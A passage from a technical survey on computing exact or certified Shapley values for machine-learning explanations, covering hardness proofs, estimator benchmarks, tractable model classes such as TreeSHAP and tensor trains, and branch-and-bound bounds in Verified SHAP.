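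*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that computing exact Shapley values is at least as hard as counting the inputs that satisfy a logical formula. The paper assumes that features are independent, in which case the marginal and conditional value functions coincide. Suppose a network takes n true-or-false inputs and outputs 1 if they satisfy a formula and 0 otherwise, and that the replacement values come from fair coin flips. The Shapley values add up to the network's output on the input being explained minus its average output. Running the network once gives the output on that input, and subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from it gives the average. Multiplying the average by 2ⁿ then gives the number of satisfying inputs.

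They also prove the converse, that the scores can be computed efficiently if average outputs can. For binary features, they raise each feature's probability p of taking its real value to (p + z)/(1 + z), for some positive z. The average output under the new probabilities, multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ, is a polynomial in z whose coefficient on zᵏ is the total of v(S) over all coalitions with k members. Computing the average for n + 1 different values of z therefore determines all these totals. Doing this once with player i's feature fixed at its real value and once with it fixed at the alternative gives the totals needed for i's score, since the Shapley weights depend only on coalition size.

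Exact values are tractable for linear regression and decision trees when the features are independent, but #P-hard for networks with sigmoid activations. They are also #P-hard for logistic regression if the output is the probability, but trivial if it is the log-odds, which are linear in the features.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that the problem is #P-hard even for a binarized network with one hidden layer. The problem also remains hard with a single baseline. The counting argument no longer applies in that case, because the scores add up to the difference between two known outputs, but *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) gives other hardness proofs.

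These are worst-case results about whole families of networks, so a particular network may still be easy, such as one that computes a linear function. A less artificial example is the digit classifier with 64 patches, whose exact values Boetius and colleagues found in 34 seconds because v was constant across large groups of coalitions. The proofs also concern growing numbers of players, so they don't imply that exact values are hard to compute for a large network with only a few players.

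The proofs do not rule out good estimates either. If v always lies between 0 and 1, the number of runs permutation sampling needs to reach any fixed margin of error grows only moderately with n. Checking the estimate is difficult because it requires the exact value.

### Benchmarks within the limit

Kolpaczki and colleagues tested SVARM on three explanation tasks with 14 players each, and say limited computing resources kept them from using more. The first task uses DistilBERT, a language model, to rate the sentiment of film reviews, with words as the players. The second uses ResNet18, an image classifier, to label photographs divided into 14 superpixels, with grey replacing missing superpixels. The third uses boosted trees to predict from 14 census features whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Both networks have millions of parameters, so these tests are small only in their number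 of players.

The film-review task is also described inconsistently, with missing words masked in the main text but removed in the appendix. A model can respond differently to a masked word than to a shorter sentence, so anyone repeating the test has to check the code to find out which v the exact values belong to.

Several of the same researchers then built similar tasks into a Python package, *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024). It comes with 100 benchmark games in 2,042 configurations. For every game with up to 16 players, the package includes a file of all the coalition values, at most 65,536 per game. Someone testing a new estimator can look up v(S) in the file without running or installing the model. For larger games, the package uses tree models and synthetic games whose exact values come from formulas.

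Most of the 100 games aren't feature attributions of single predictions. In many of them the players are training examples or members of an ensemble, and v is the accuracy of the resulting model. According to the package's list of games, 24 explain single predictions by enumeration, and 18 of those explain tree models. The other six, with 30 inputs each, explain neural networks:

- a small network that predicts Californian house prices from 8 features, once with marginal and once with conditional values;
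- ResNet18 with 14 superpixels;
- a vision transformer with 9 patches and another with 16;
- a language model on film reviews of up to 14 words.

The overall ranking of estimators on *shapiq* is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on networks. Muschalik and colleagues found that the ranking varied strongly between applications. KernelSHAP and its relatives did best on explanations of single predictions, while the SVARM family did best when the players were training data. Muschalik and colleagues attribute SVARM's result to the strong effect of coalition size on v in those games, since SVARM's refined versions group coalitions by size.

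*BONES* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2024) is a separate benchmark for learned explainers. It covers FastSHAP, DASP and ViT-Shapley, a learned explainer for vision transformers, and includes sampling methods for comparison. For tabular data, the default model is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the five datasets have 6, 9, 10, 12 and 23 features. With 23 features, there are 8.4 million coalitions. Evaluating all of them at the rate assumed above takes 14 minutes per input, or almost a day for 100 inputs.

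*BONES* accepts either exact values or regression-based estimates as its "ground truth", so a reader has to check which one a result used. A regression-based reference has its own sampling error, which the KernelSHAP variants under test may share. For images, the benchmark uses a small vision transformer and a 14 × 14 grid, so enumeration would involve 2¹⁹⁶ coalitions, roughly 10⁵⁹. In their image example, Napolitano and Cagliero instead measure how the prediction changes as they add or remove the highest-scoring regions. This checks whether those regions matter to the model but doesn't measure the error in the Shapley values.

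Later work used other methods to compute exact values for larger games. Witter and colleagues did this for random forests, and Boetius and colleagues used certified bounds to get exact values for neural networks with up to 25 features.

### When the budget covers the whole game

Another problem with small games is that a feasible sampling budget can cover nearly all of the coalitions. Kolpaczki and colleagues point this out for their own 14-player tasks. At a budget of 2¹⁴ evaluations, KernelSHAP and Stratified SVARM⁺, a version of their method that never draws the same coalition twice, both have exactly zero error because they have enumerated every coalition. With 60 players, the same budget covers about one coalition in 70 trillion.

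The error starts to shrink for this reason well before it reaches zero. In simple random sampling without repeats, the variance of an average is roughly 1 − m/2ⁿ times what it would be with repeats, when m coalitions are drawn. The variance halves when the sample covers half of the coalitions and falls to a tenth at 90 per cent. Estimators with unequal weights don't follow this formula exactly, and the effect can begin much earlier if they evaluate the smallest and largest coalitions first. With 14 players, the 938 coalitions that have one to three members or lack one to three make up 6 per cent of all coalitions but carry 66 per cent of the weight in KernelSHAP's regression. With 60 players, the 938 coalitions with the highest weights carry only 24 per cent.

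Small games also distort comparisons between estimators. Permutation sampling evaluates some coalitions more than once, so its error is still falling slowly after 2ⁿ evaluations, when a method that avoids repeats is already exact. Kolpaczki and colleagues built the repeat-free version of their method because KernelSHAP had this advantage. In larger games, avoiding repeats still saves some evaluations of the smallest and largest coalitions, but it can't bring the error to zero with any practical number of evaluations.

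When a game is small, a learned explainer can see every coalition during training. Monks, the smallest dataset in *BONES*, has 6 features and 302 training inputs. Each input has 64 coalitions, which gives 19,328 input-coalition pairs, few enough for training to cover them all. Napolitano and Cagliero report that the neural estimators consistently beat the traditional ones on this dataset in a comparison of error and computing time. But the exact values for any input can be computed with 64 evaluations, so this result is weak evidence about cases where an estimator is needed.

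A budget that is modest for a large game can be excessive for a small one. At 100 evaluations per player, the coverage is as follows:

| Players | Evaluations | Share of all coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | three times as many as exist |
| 10 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 29% |
| 14 | 1,400 | 8.5% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

Several signs suggest that a published test has this fault:

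- The largest budget is more than about a tenth of 2ⁿ. If a paper gives its budget in permutations, multiply by n to get the approximate number of evaluations.
- A sampling method's error drops to zero or to the level of rounding error. This can also happen if v is linear, or with paired sampling if v has only two-player interactions, so check the budget before deciding on the cause.
- On a plot with logarithmic axes, the error follows a straight line and then bends sharply downwards at the right-hand edge. A surrogate that fits better with more data can produce a similar bend. If the bend moves with 2ⁿ from one game to the next, exhaustion is the likelier cause.
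- Methods that avoid repeats pull away from permutation sampling only at the largest budgets.
- The headline result averages games of very different sizes at a single budget, or comes from the largest budget alone.

Such a test may still be informative at its smaller budgets. With 14 players and 1,400 evaluations, the formula for simple random sampling gives a reduction in typical error of only about 4 per cent. Estimators that start with the smallest and largest coalitions may gain more, so the safest comparison uses the lowest budgets at which every method runs properly.

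## Exact values from models and games with a solvable structure

Enumeration takes 2ⁿ evaluations because it ignores how the values of different coalitions are related. In some games and models, these values follow a known pattern that lets a program handle a huge number of coalitions in one step. The result is still exact, and the number of players can reach hundreds or thousands.

### Sums of unanimity games

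A unanimity game consists of a set of players T and an amount α. It pays α to any coalition that contains the whole of T and nothing to any other coalition. A player outside T never changes the value and so gets a Shapley value of zero. The members of T are interchangeable and their scores must add up to α, so each gets α/|T|. Since Shapley values add across games, the scores for a sum of unanimity games are

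$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\alpha_T}{|T|}$$

where the sum runs over the sets that contain player i. Fumagalli and colleagues trace this formula to a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi.

The neuron v = max(0, 2a + b + c − 2) is a sum of two unanimity games, each with α = 1. The first equals 1 when a and b are both present, and the second equals 1 when a and c are both present. Player a gets 1/2 from each game, b gets 1/2 from the first and c gets 1/2 from the second, so the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Raising the threshold to 3 makes the neuron a single unanimity game on {a, b, c}, in which each player gets 1/3.

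Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of unanimity games, and the amounts follow from the coalition values:

$$\alpha_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

For the set {a, b, c} in the first neuron, this gives 2 − 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, so there is no three-player term. But a game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 of these amounts, and computing them all for an unknown v takes as many evaluations as enumeration. The decomposition saves work only if most of the amounts are zero and the tester knows which ones are nonzero.

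The easy way to get exact scores is to invent the game. A tester can pick the number of players, draw sets of players and amounts at random, and give the estimator a function that returns v(S). With 200 players and 1,000 sets of ten players each, computing the exact scores takes 10,000 additions. Players who belong to no set are a useful check on the code because their exact scores are zero. Kolpaczki and colleagues also used synthetic games to test SVARM.

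The tester's choice of sets affects which estimators do well. If no set has more than two members, paired sampling gives exact answers. Large sets probably put OddSHAP at a disadvantage, because it needs a few Fourier terms to account for most of the effect. A unanimity game on ten players is a single term in the formula above but has 1,024 Fourier terms of equal magnitude. Random games can show how an estimator responds to different kinds of interaction, but not which kinds a trained model contains.

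### Linear and additive models

For a linear model with baseline x′, v(S) is β₀ plus βⱼxⱼ for each feature in S and βⱼx′ⱼ for each feature outside it. When feature i joins, βᵢxᵢ replaces βᵢx′ᵢ and nothing else changes:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \beta_i (x_i - x'_i)$$

Feature i's marginal contribution, βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), is the same for every coalition S. The Shapley weights sum to 1, so the weighted average of these contributions, which is the Shapley value, is also βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). For marginal Shapley values, averaging over the background rows replaces x′ᵢ with the mean of feature i.

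The derivation fails for conditional values because keeping one feature changes the expected values of features correlated with it, as in the earlier example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

An additive model replaces each product βⱼxⱼ with any function gⱼ(xⱼ). The same terms cancel, and feature i's marginal Shapley value is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the background rows. gᵢ has to be applied before averaging. If gᵢ(x) = x², the input's value is 3 and the two background values are 0 and 2, the average of gᵢ is 2 and the score is 7. Applying gᵢ to the average background value, 1, gives a score of 8, which is the baseline Shapley value with the average input as the baseline, not the marginal value. Testing on a linear model won't reveal this mistake because both calculations give the same answer.

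Some additive models also contain functions of two features. Each such function defines a two-player game with four coalition values. The other features don't affect this game, and adding players who contribute nothing doesn't change the Shapley values of the rest, so a program can compute exact scores for each function separately and add them up. A model with 50 features and a function for each of the 1,225 pairs needs at most 4,900 coalition values for the pairs, while enumerating every coalition of the 50 features needs about 10¹⁵. In general, the number of coalition values needed is at most the number of functions times 2ᵏ, where k is the number of features in the largest function.

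### TreeSHAP on a small tree

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed, computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and for ensembles that add or average many trees. Witter and colleagues describe a version that works through the leaves one path at a time. Suppose a tree scores loan applications from 0 to 100:

- Income of 40,000 or less: 10.
- Income above 40,000, debt of 20,000 or less: 90.
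- Income above 40,000, debt above 20,000, age above 30: 60.
- Income above 40,000, debt above 20,000, age 30 or under: 30.

The applicant has an income of 50,000, a debt of 10,000 and an age of 25, and scores 90. The baseline has an income of 30,000, a debt of 30,000 and an age of 45, and scores 10. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each leaf, look at the features tested on the way there. Check whether the applicant's value, the baseline's value or both would pass all the tests on that feature. If neither would, skip the leaf, because no mixture of the two inputs can reach it.
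2. If only the applicant's value passes, a coalition must keep the feature to reach the leaf. If only the baseline's value passes, a coalition must leave it out. If both pass, the feature makes no difference.
3. Let s be the number of features to keep, t the number to leave out and L the leaf's score. Give each feature to keep L × (s − 1)! t!/(s + t)!, and each feature to leave out −L × s! (t − 1)!/(s + t)!.
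4. Add up each feature's amounts over all leaves.

| Leaf score | Keep | Leave out | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | income | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | income, debt | – | +45 | +45 | 0 |
| 60 | income | debt, age | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| 30 | income, age | debt | +5 | −10 | +5 |
| Shapley value | | | 60 | 25 | −5 |

The scores add up to 80, the difference between the two outputs, and enumerating the eight coalitions gives the same three values.

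The fractions in step 3 come from the definition of the Shapley value as an average over random orders in which features join one at a time. The tree reaches a leaf when the last of the features to keep joins, provided that none of the features to leave out has joined yet. A particular feature to keep completes the set in (s − 1)! t! of the (s + t)! possible orders of these features. The tree moves away from the leaf when the first of the features to leave out joins, which gives the negative fraction. The order of all other features doesn't matter, so their number doesn't enter the formula.

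For marginal values, TreeSHAP repeats the calculation for every background row and averages the results. With 500 trees of 64 leaves each and 100 background rows, it makes at most 3.2 million leaf visits per input, regardless of the number of features.

TreeSHAP also refers to a second algorithm with a different value function. The version above, usually called interventional, computes baseline or marginal values. The second, called path-dependent, uses no background rows. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

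The path-dependent and marginal values can differ considerably. Suppose half of all training rows have debts of 20,000 or less, but three quarters of the rows with incomes above 40,000 do. For the coalition that keeps the applicant's income and age, the path-dependent v is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75, while the marginal v over the training rows is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60. The conditional value can differ from both, because it depends on the debts of 25-year-olds with an income of 50,000. Each algorithm is exact for its own value function, so a tester has to check which one produced the reference.

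Each leaf stands for all the coalitions that keep one set of features and leave out another. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same kind of grouping works for some causal models. In that paper, v(S) is the expected outcome after an intervention fixes the variables in S at their observed values. Fixing another variable doesn't change v(S) if that variable affects the outcome only through variables that are already fixed. In one of the paper's diagrams, fixing the third variable alone has the same effect as fixing the first four, so eight coalitions share one value. The computation required by the exact algorithm is proportional to the number of such groups, which ranges from about n to 2ⁿ for n variables. These values are a reference only for estimators that use the same interventions.

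### Networks with restricted interactions

Researchers have also designed neural networks whose exact Shapley values take little compute. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) builds one out of unanimity games. Each unit has a set of input variables and outputs its normal value if all of them are present, or zero if a baseline value replaces any of them. The network enforces this by multiplying a unit's weighted sum by zero whenever any earlier unit feeding it is zero. The final output is a weighted sum of all the units.

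Each unit is then a unanimity game whose amount is the unit's value times its output weight. One ordinary run of the network gives all the amounts. Dividing each amount equally among the variables in its set, then adding up each variable's shares, gives the Shapley values. This extra work is proportional to the number of variables times the number of units, which is negligible next to the run. HarsanyiNet has versions for tabular data and for images. It restricts the form of the interactions but not how many variables can interact, whereas the earlier ShapNet allows at most four in the published setting and multiplies the computation for a run by 2⁴. An existing network can't be converted, so the tester has to train a HarsanyiNet from scratch and explain that network instead.

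Graph neural networks need a smaller change, and some need none. A graph network for molecules stores a list of numbers for each atom and updates it from the atom's neighbours, once per layer. After two layers, an atom's numbers depend only on atoms up to two bonds away. If the network then adds up or averages the atoms' numbers and applies a linear output layer, v is a sum of small games, one per atom. For a two-layer network and a chain of 30 atoms, each game has at most five players and 32 coalitions, so 960 coalition values are enough.

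Real molecules have branches and rings, which make the games larger. In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) explain the prediction that a 30-atom molecule causes mutations. Their algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, takes 7,693 model runs, compared with about a billion for enumeration. It replaces the features of missing atoms with the molecule's average features. The exact scores are for the network's output before it is converted to a probability, because the conversion would make distant atoms interact. Non-linear final layers cause the same problem, and they confirmed that interactions in such networks extend beyond the neighbourhoods. The number of model runs grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhoods, so it rises steeply with more layers or denser graphs.

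### Tensor trains and product kernels

The sum over coalitions also simplifies when v is a product with one factor per player. A tensor train is a function of this kind. It stores one set of matrices per feature, the feature's value selects a matrix from the set, and the output is the product of the selected matrices. With a single baseline, let Kᵢ be feature i's matrix when a coalition keeps it and Rᵢ the matrix when the baseline replaces it. Multiplying out

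$$(R_1 + zK_1)(R_2 + zK_2)\cdots(R_n + zK_n)$$

produces the value of every coalition exactly once, multiplied by z to the power of the coalition's size. The product is therefore a polynomial in z like the one in Van den Broeck and colleagues' argument about average outputs, and computing it for n + 1 values of z leads to the Shapley values in the same way.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* extends this to marginal values. It proves that exact computation takes polynomial time if both the model and the data distribution are tensor trains, and that parallel hardware can make it much faster. The chain structure is essential, since the problem is #P-hard for general tensor networks, whose matrices can be connected in any arrangement. The paper also shows how to convert a decision tree into a tensor train.

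*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) presents TN-SHAP, which fits a tensor network to another model as a surrogate. It then computes the surrogate's Shapley values exactly, with a number of runs that grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. On regression models for standard tabular datasets, it took milliseconds per input and was 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling at similar accuracy. The values are exact only for the surrogate, so a tester can use them as a reference only by treating the fitted tensor network, rather than the original model, as the model to explain.

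Product-kernel methods reach the largest numbers of features. They include many support vector machines and kernel ridge regressions, which predict by comparing the input with each training example. The similarity to one example is a product of one factor per feature, such as exp(−γ(xⱼ − zⱼ)²), where xⱼ and zⱼ are the input's and the example's values for feature j. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) computes the scores of all n features in time proportional to n². It defines v(S) by setting the factor of every missing feature to 1, as if the input matched every training example on that feature. This differs from baseline, marginal and conditional value functions. An estimator that accepts any function v can still use this one, but an estimator that builds v from background rows would estimate a different quantity.

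*QuadraSHAP* (2026) introduces a faster method for the same value function. Like multilinear extension sampling, it averages over the probability q that each other player is present. For a product with factors kⱼ, the expected marginal contribution at a given q is itself a product:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 (k_i - 1)\prod_{j \neq i}(1 - q + q\,k_j)\,dq$$

With two factors of 0.5 and 0.2, the four coalition values are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula gives the first feature −0.5 times the average of 1 − 0.8q over q from 0 to 1, which is −0.3, and enumerating the four coalitions gives the same value. For the full model, the method evaluates such products at a few values of q and adds up the results for all training examples.

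In tests on synthetic data with up to 5,000 features, five or six values of q were enough to certify an error of at most 10⁻⁶. With 5,000 features, the calculation took 0.3 seconds per input on an ordinary processor. The exact method took 79 seconds with 1,000 features and did not finish within five minutes with 2,000. The faster method's results are approximations, but their error has a known bound, which is far smaller than the errors a test would normally need to detect.

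### Testing estimators on tree models

Witter and colleagues used exact values from tree models to test estimators on up to 101 features. Musco and Witter had already run such tests for Shapley values, and the new path-by-path algorithm extended them to related scores that weight coalitions differently. The comparison covers eight datasets. The four with fewer than 30 features use a neural network, with exact values from enumeration, and the other four use a random forest. All eight use the baseline value function with a single baseline input.

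The error measure is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact values. The table gives its mean, in millionths, at a budget of 40 evaluations per feature:

| Dataset | Features | Model | TreeMSR | LeverageSHAP | KernelSHAP | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | network | 17 | 543 | 1,570 | 4,260 |
| Forest Fires | 13 | network | 29 | 79 | 70 | 233 |
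| Real Estate | 15 | network | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bike Sharing | 16 | network | 620 | 1,910 | 2,810 | 5,870 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | forest | 314 | 973 | 2,300 | 1,070 |
| Independent | 60 | forest | 71 | 79 | 150 | 274 |
| NHANES | 79 | forest | 0.03 | 9.3 | 13 | 27 |
| Communities | 101 | forest | 26 | 65 | 92 | 103 |
| Mean | | | 135 | 457 | 876 | 1,480 |

TreeMSR has the lowest error on seven of the eight datasets. Its mean squared error is 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. The corresponding ratios of typical errors are the square roots of these, 1.8, 2.5 and 3.3.

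The results behind these averages differ greatly between datasets. Bike Sharing, an enumerated network with 16 features, accounts for more than half of the mean for both TreeMSR and LeverageSHAP. On the four forests alone, TreeMSR outperforms LeverageSHAP by a factor of 2.7, but the factor is about 280 on NHANES and close to 1 on Independent. On Real Estate, every method is nearly exact, including permutation sampling. A model with almost no interactions would produce this result, so the dataset is little help in comparing the estimators.

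The larger datasets avoid the problem of budgets large enough to evaluate every coalition. Witter and colleagues used up to 640 evaluations per feature. With 12 features, that is 7,680 evaluations for only 4,096 coalitions, but with 30 features it covers less than 0.002 per cent of them. Only the exact values from tree models allowed them to measure errors at high budgets without this distortion, although a forest may differ from a neural network in ways that affect the ranking of estimators.

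Fumagalli and colleagues later ran a similar test with boosted trees. They used interventional TreeSHAP with 50 background rows to compute marginal values for datasets with 15 to 101 features, and explained 30 predictions from each. At budgets of roughly 100 evaluations per feature, OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four datasets with 60 or more features.

Two estimators ranked in opposite order in the two tests on the breast cancer data. Witter and colleagues found TreeMSR's squared error to be about a third of LeverageSHAP's. In the later test, the same type of tree-based estimator had about nine times LeverageSHAP's error. The tests differ in the model, the value function, the budget and the software that fits the surrogate trees, so the cause is unclear. Still, the reversal shows that one tree model is not enough to rank estimators, even for a single dataset.

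### Choosing a reference

The options differ in the number of players they reach, the value functions they support and how closely the model resembles an ordinary trained network:

| Reference | Players reached | Value function | Resemblance to an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of unanimity games | Any number | The invented game itself | None: there is no model or data |
| Linear or additive model | Any number | Baseline, marginal | Low: no interactions beyond those in the formula |
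| Tree ensemble | 101 in the tests above | Baseline, marginal, path-dependent | Moderate: trained on real data, but the output changes in steps |
| HarsanyiNet | Tabular data and images | Baseline | Fairly high: a trained network, but with all-or-nothing units |
| Graph network with linear final layers | 30 atoms | Baseline | Highest: trained in the usual way, but only nearby nodes interact |
| Tensor train | Polynomial cost in the number of features | Baseline, marginal | Low: a chain of matrices |
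| Product-kernel method | 5,000 | Missing factors set to 1 | Moderate: trained and smooth, but not a network |

Tree ensembles are the most practical choice for marginal values on tabular data with dozens of features. The software is widely available, the models are trained on real data, and many people want explanations of tree models. If the estimator fits trees, a product-kernel model is a useful second reference because its smooth output is harder for trees to approximate. The product-kernel model only works for estimators that accept any v.

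Graph networks are the best choice for getting exact values from a normally trained network. Estimators that assume only nearby players interact, such as L-Shapley, have an advantage on graph networks, so good results there may not hold for networks that connect every input to every other. Invented games are most useful before these tests, for finding errors in the code and seeing how accuracy changes as interactions grow. None of the options in the table provides exact conditional values for correlated features.

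## Certified bounds on the Shapley values of neural networks

Most neural networks lack the structure that lets a program compute exact Shapley values for trees, additive models and graph networks. Verified SHAP, an algorithm that Boetius and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes an ordinary trained network and computes certified bounds for each player, a lower and an upper limit that provably enclose the exact value. It starts with a wide interval for each player and narrows it in steps. Given enough time, the two limits meet at the exact value. If the program stops early, the midpoint of the interval can still serve as a reference, because its error is at most half the distance between the limits.

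The method saves time by handling many coalitions together. If a program can prove that a billion coalitions all have the same value, it can add their total weight to the sum without running the network on each one.

### Turning coalitions into ranges of inputs

Verified SHAP describes a coalition by a mask, a list of numbers with one entry mⱼ per player. The entry is 1 if the coalition keeps player j and 0 if it doesn't. With xⱼ as the feature's real value and zⱼ as its replacement, the network receives

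$$m_j x_j + (1 - m_j) z_j$$

The algorithm covers many coalitions at once by letting some mask entries take any value from 0 to 1. For example, if a loan applicant earns 50,000 and the baseline income is 30,000, the income input can take any value from 30,000 to 50,000. Each coalition uses one end of this range, so bounds on the network's output that hold throughout the range also hold for every coalition covered. Including the values in between can make the bounds wider than necessary.

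Boetius and colleagues measured this extra width on three datasets with 12, 16 and 20 features. They enumerated all coalitions to find the true range of v, then used an exact optimisation method to find its range over the relaxed masks. The relaxation added very little, and nearly all of the unnecessary width came from the next step, which computes bounds on the output.

### Propagating bounds through the network

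Bound propagation derives a range for a network's output from a range for each input, usually one layer at a time. It comes from neural network verification, where researchers try to prove statements such as "no change of this size to the image alters the classification".

The simplest version is interval bound propagation. To get the upper limit of a neuron's weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. To get the lower limit, it does the opposite. A rectified linear unit never decreases as its weighted sum grows, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits on the neuron's output. For example, if the masks a, b and c each lie between 0 and 1, the neuron v = max(0, 2a + b + c − 2) has a weighted sum between −2 and 2 and an output between 0 and 2.

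Interval propagation ignores the dependence between neurons that share inputs. Suppose a network computes max(0, b + 1) − max(0, b), with b between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives bounds of 0 and 2 for the difference, which is actually 1 for every b in the range.

Linear bound propagation tracks each neuron's output with formulas instead of just numerical limits. Both neurons in this example are linear over the range, with outputs b + 1 and b, so subtracting the formulas gives exactly 1. If a neuron's weighted sum y can be positive or negative, no single line matches its output, so the method encloses the output between two lines. For y between −2 and 2, max(0, y) lies between 0 and 1 + y/2. These lines are 1 apart at y = 0, and such gaps can build up from layer to layer. A gap disappears once the sign of y is certain,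 so narrower input ranges give tighter limits.

Versions of linear bound propagation differ in how tight their bounds are and how long they take to compute. CROWN, the standard version, ran out of memory on every network in Boetius and colleagues' comparison. They chose CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear formulas for the output.

For the marginal value function, the program computes bounds on the output for each background row, then averages the lower and upper bounds separately. With a single baseline, there is only one row.

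### Splitting the coalitions and weighting the branches

The first interval is usually too wide to be useful. Verified SHAP narrows it with branch and bound, a technique that divides a problem into parts and bounds each part separately. A branch is a set of coalitions that all contain certain players and lack certain others, with the remaining players undecided. To find the Shapley value of player i, the algorithm starts with one branch that holds every coalition without i. It then picks an undecided player j and splits the branch into coalitions with j and those without.

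Each branch needs a weight, the total Shapley weight of its coalitions. Let r be the number of players that every coalition in the branch must contain, and let s be the number of players decided either way, so that s − r players must be absent. Neither number includes i. The weight is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

Boetius and colleagues derive this formula with an integral, but it also follows from random joining orders. Player i and the s decided players can join in (s + 1)! orders. The players ahead of i form a coalition in the branch if all r required players join before i and all s − r excluded players join after it, which happens in r!(s − r)! of the orders. The weight is therefore r!(s − r)!/(s + 1)!. The undecided players may join at any point, so the total number of players doesn't affect the weight.

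The lower bound on the Shapley value is the sum, over all branches, of each branch's weight times its lower limit on i's marginal contribution. The upper bound is the same sum with the upper limits.

For player a of the neuron v = max(0, 2a + b + c − 2), the marginal contribution is max(0, b + c) − max(0, b + c − 2). The second term is always zero, so the contribution equals b + c. Splitting first on b and then on c gives these branches:

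| Splits made | Branch | r | s | Weight | Limits on a's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all coalitions without a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| b | with b | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 to 2 |
| b | without b | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| b and c | with b and c | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| b and c | with b, without c | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| b and c | with c, without b | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| b and c | without b or c | 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |

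Before any split, the bounds on a's Shapley value are [0, 2]. After the split on b, the lower bound is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5 and the upper bound is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5. After the split on c, both bounds equal the exact value, 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 0 = 1.

When the program splits a branch, it can compute the new weights from the old one. The part with the new player gets (r + 1)/(s + 2) of the old weight, and the part without it gets the rest. In the table, the branch with b has r = s = 1 and a weight of 1/2, so the coalitions that also contain c get two thirds of that, or 1/3.

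A branch closes when its two limits coincide, which can happen only if the marginal contribution is the same for every coalition in the branch. The program then adds the branch's share to a running total and removes the branch from memory. In the worst case, splitting continues until every branch holds a single coalition. The inputs are then fixed and the limits coincide, so the algorithm always finishes, although it may produce as many branches as there are coalitions to enumerate.

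Boetius and colleagues describe the closing condition more loosely, writing that the algorithm finishes once the marginal contribution is linear on every branch. They illustrate this with a diagram in which one split is enough. The neuron is a counterexample, because player a's contribution, b + c, is linear from the start, yet the bounds meet only after splits on both b and c. The claim holds when one linear formula describes the network throughout the branch, both with and without i, because i then adds the same amount to every coalition. Here the neuron is on when a is present and off when a is absent, so two formulas apply.

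A different rule could close linear branches early. Coalitions containing b have half the total weight, and so do coalitions containing c, so the rule could compute the weighted average of b + c as 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 without splitting. The published algorithm can't use this shortcut because it converts each formula into two limits before applying the weights.

### Bounding all players at once

A separate run for each player would repeat much of the work, since the coalitions with neither a nor b appear in the runs for both players. The full algorithm therefore splits the set of all coalitions only once and bounds v itself, not the marginal contributions. Each branch then enters player i's score in one of these ways:

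- If its coalitions contain i, the program adds the weighted limits on v.
- If its coalitions lack i, the program subtracts them.
- If i is undecided, the program does both. The result can lie anywhere between minus and plus the width of the limits, times the weight.

The weights follow the same formula, with r and s counting only players other than i. For the neuron, the bounds on the three scores narrow as follows:

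| Step | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| Split on a | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Split the coalitions with a on b | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Split both of the resulting branches on c | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a, v is zero whether or not b and c are present, so that branch closes after the first split. The program covers all eight coalitions with five branches. In larger games, a branch that closes early can contain billions of coalitions.

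Boetius and colleagues prove that the single-player version is exact at the first step for any linear model if it uses linear bound propagation. The proof doesn't carry over to the version that shares branches, which closes a branch only if v is constant there. In a linear model, v changes with every undecided player that has any effect. By the published formulas, the shared version would have to split a linear model with 20 such players into all 2²⁰ coalitions. A game is therefore easy for the shared version when large groups of coalitions have the same output, and a nearly linear model isn't necessarily easy.

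The order of the splits also affects the running time. The program splits up to 4,096 branches at a time on a graphics card, choosing those with the largest product of weight and width. Within each branch, it splits on the player with the largest gradient limit, since v may change most along that player's mask. Splitting on players in a fixed order reached exact values about as fast, but on the two largest of six datasets it did not reduce the half-range to 10 per cent of the network's output within 400 seconds. Trying every possible split before choosing one took too long on all datasets with 23 or more features.

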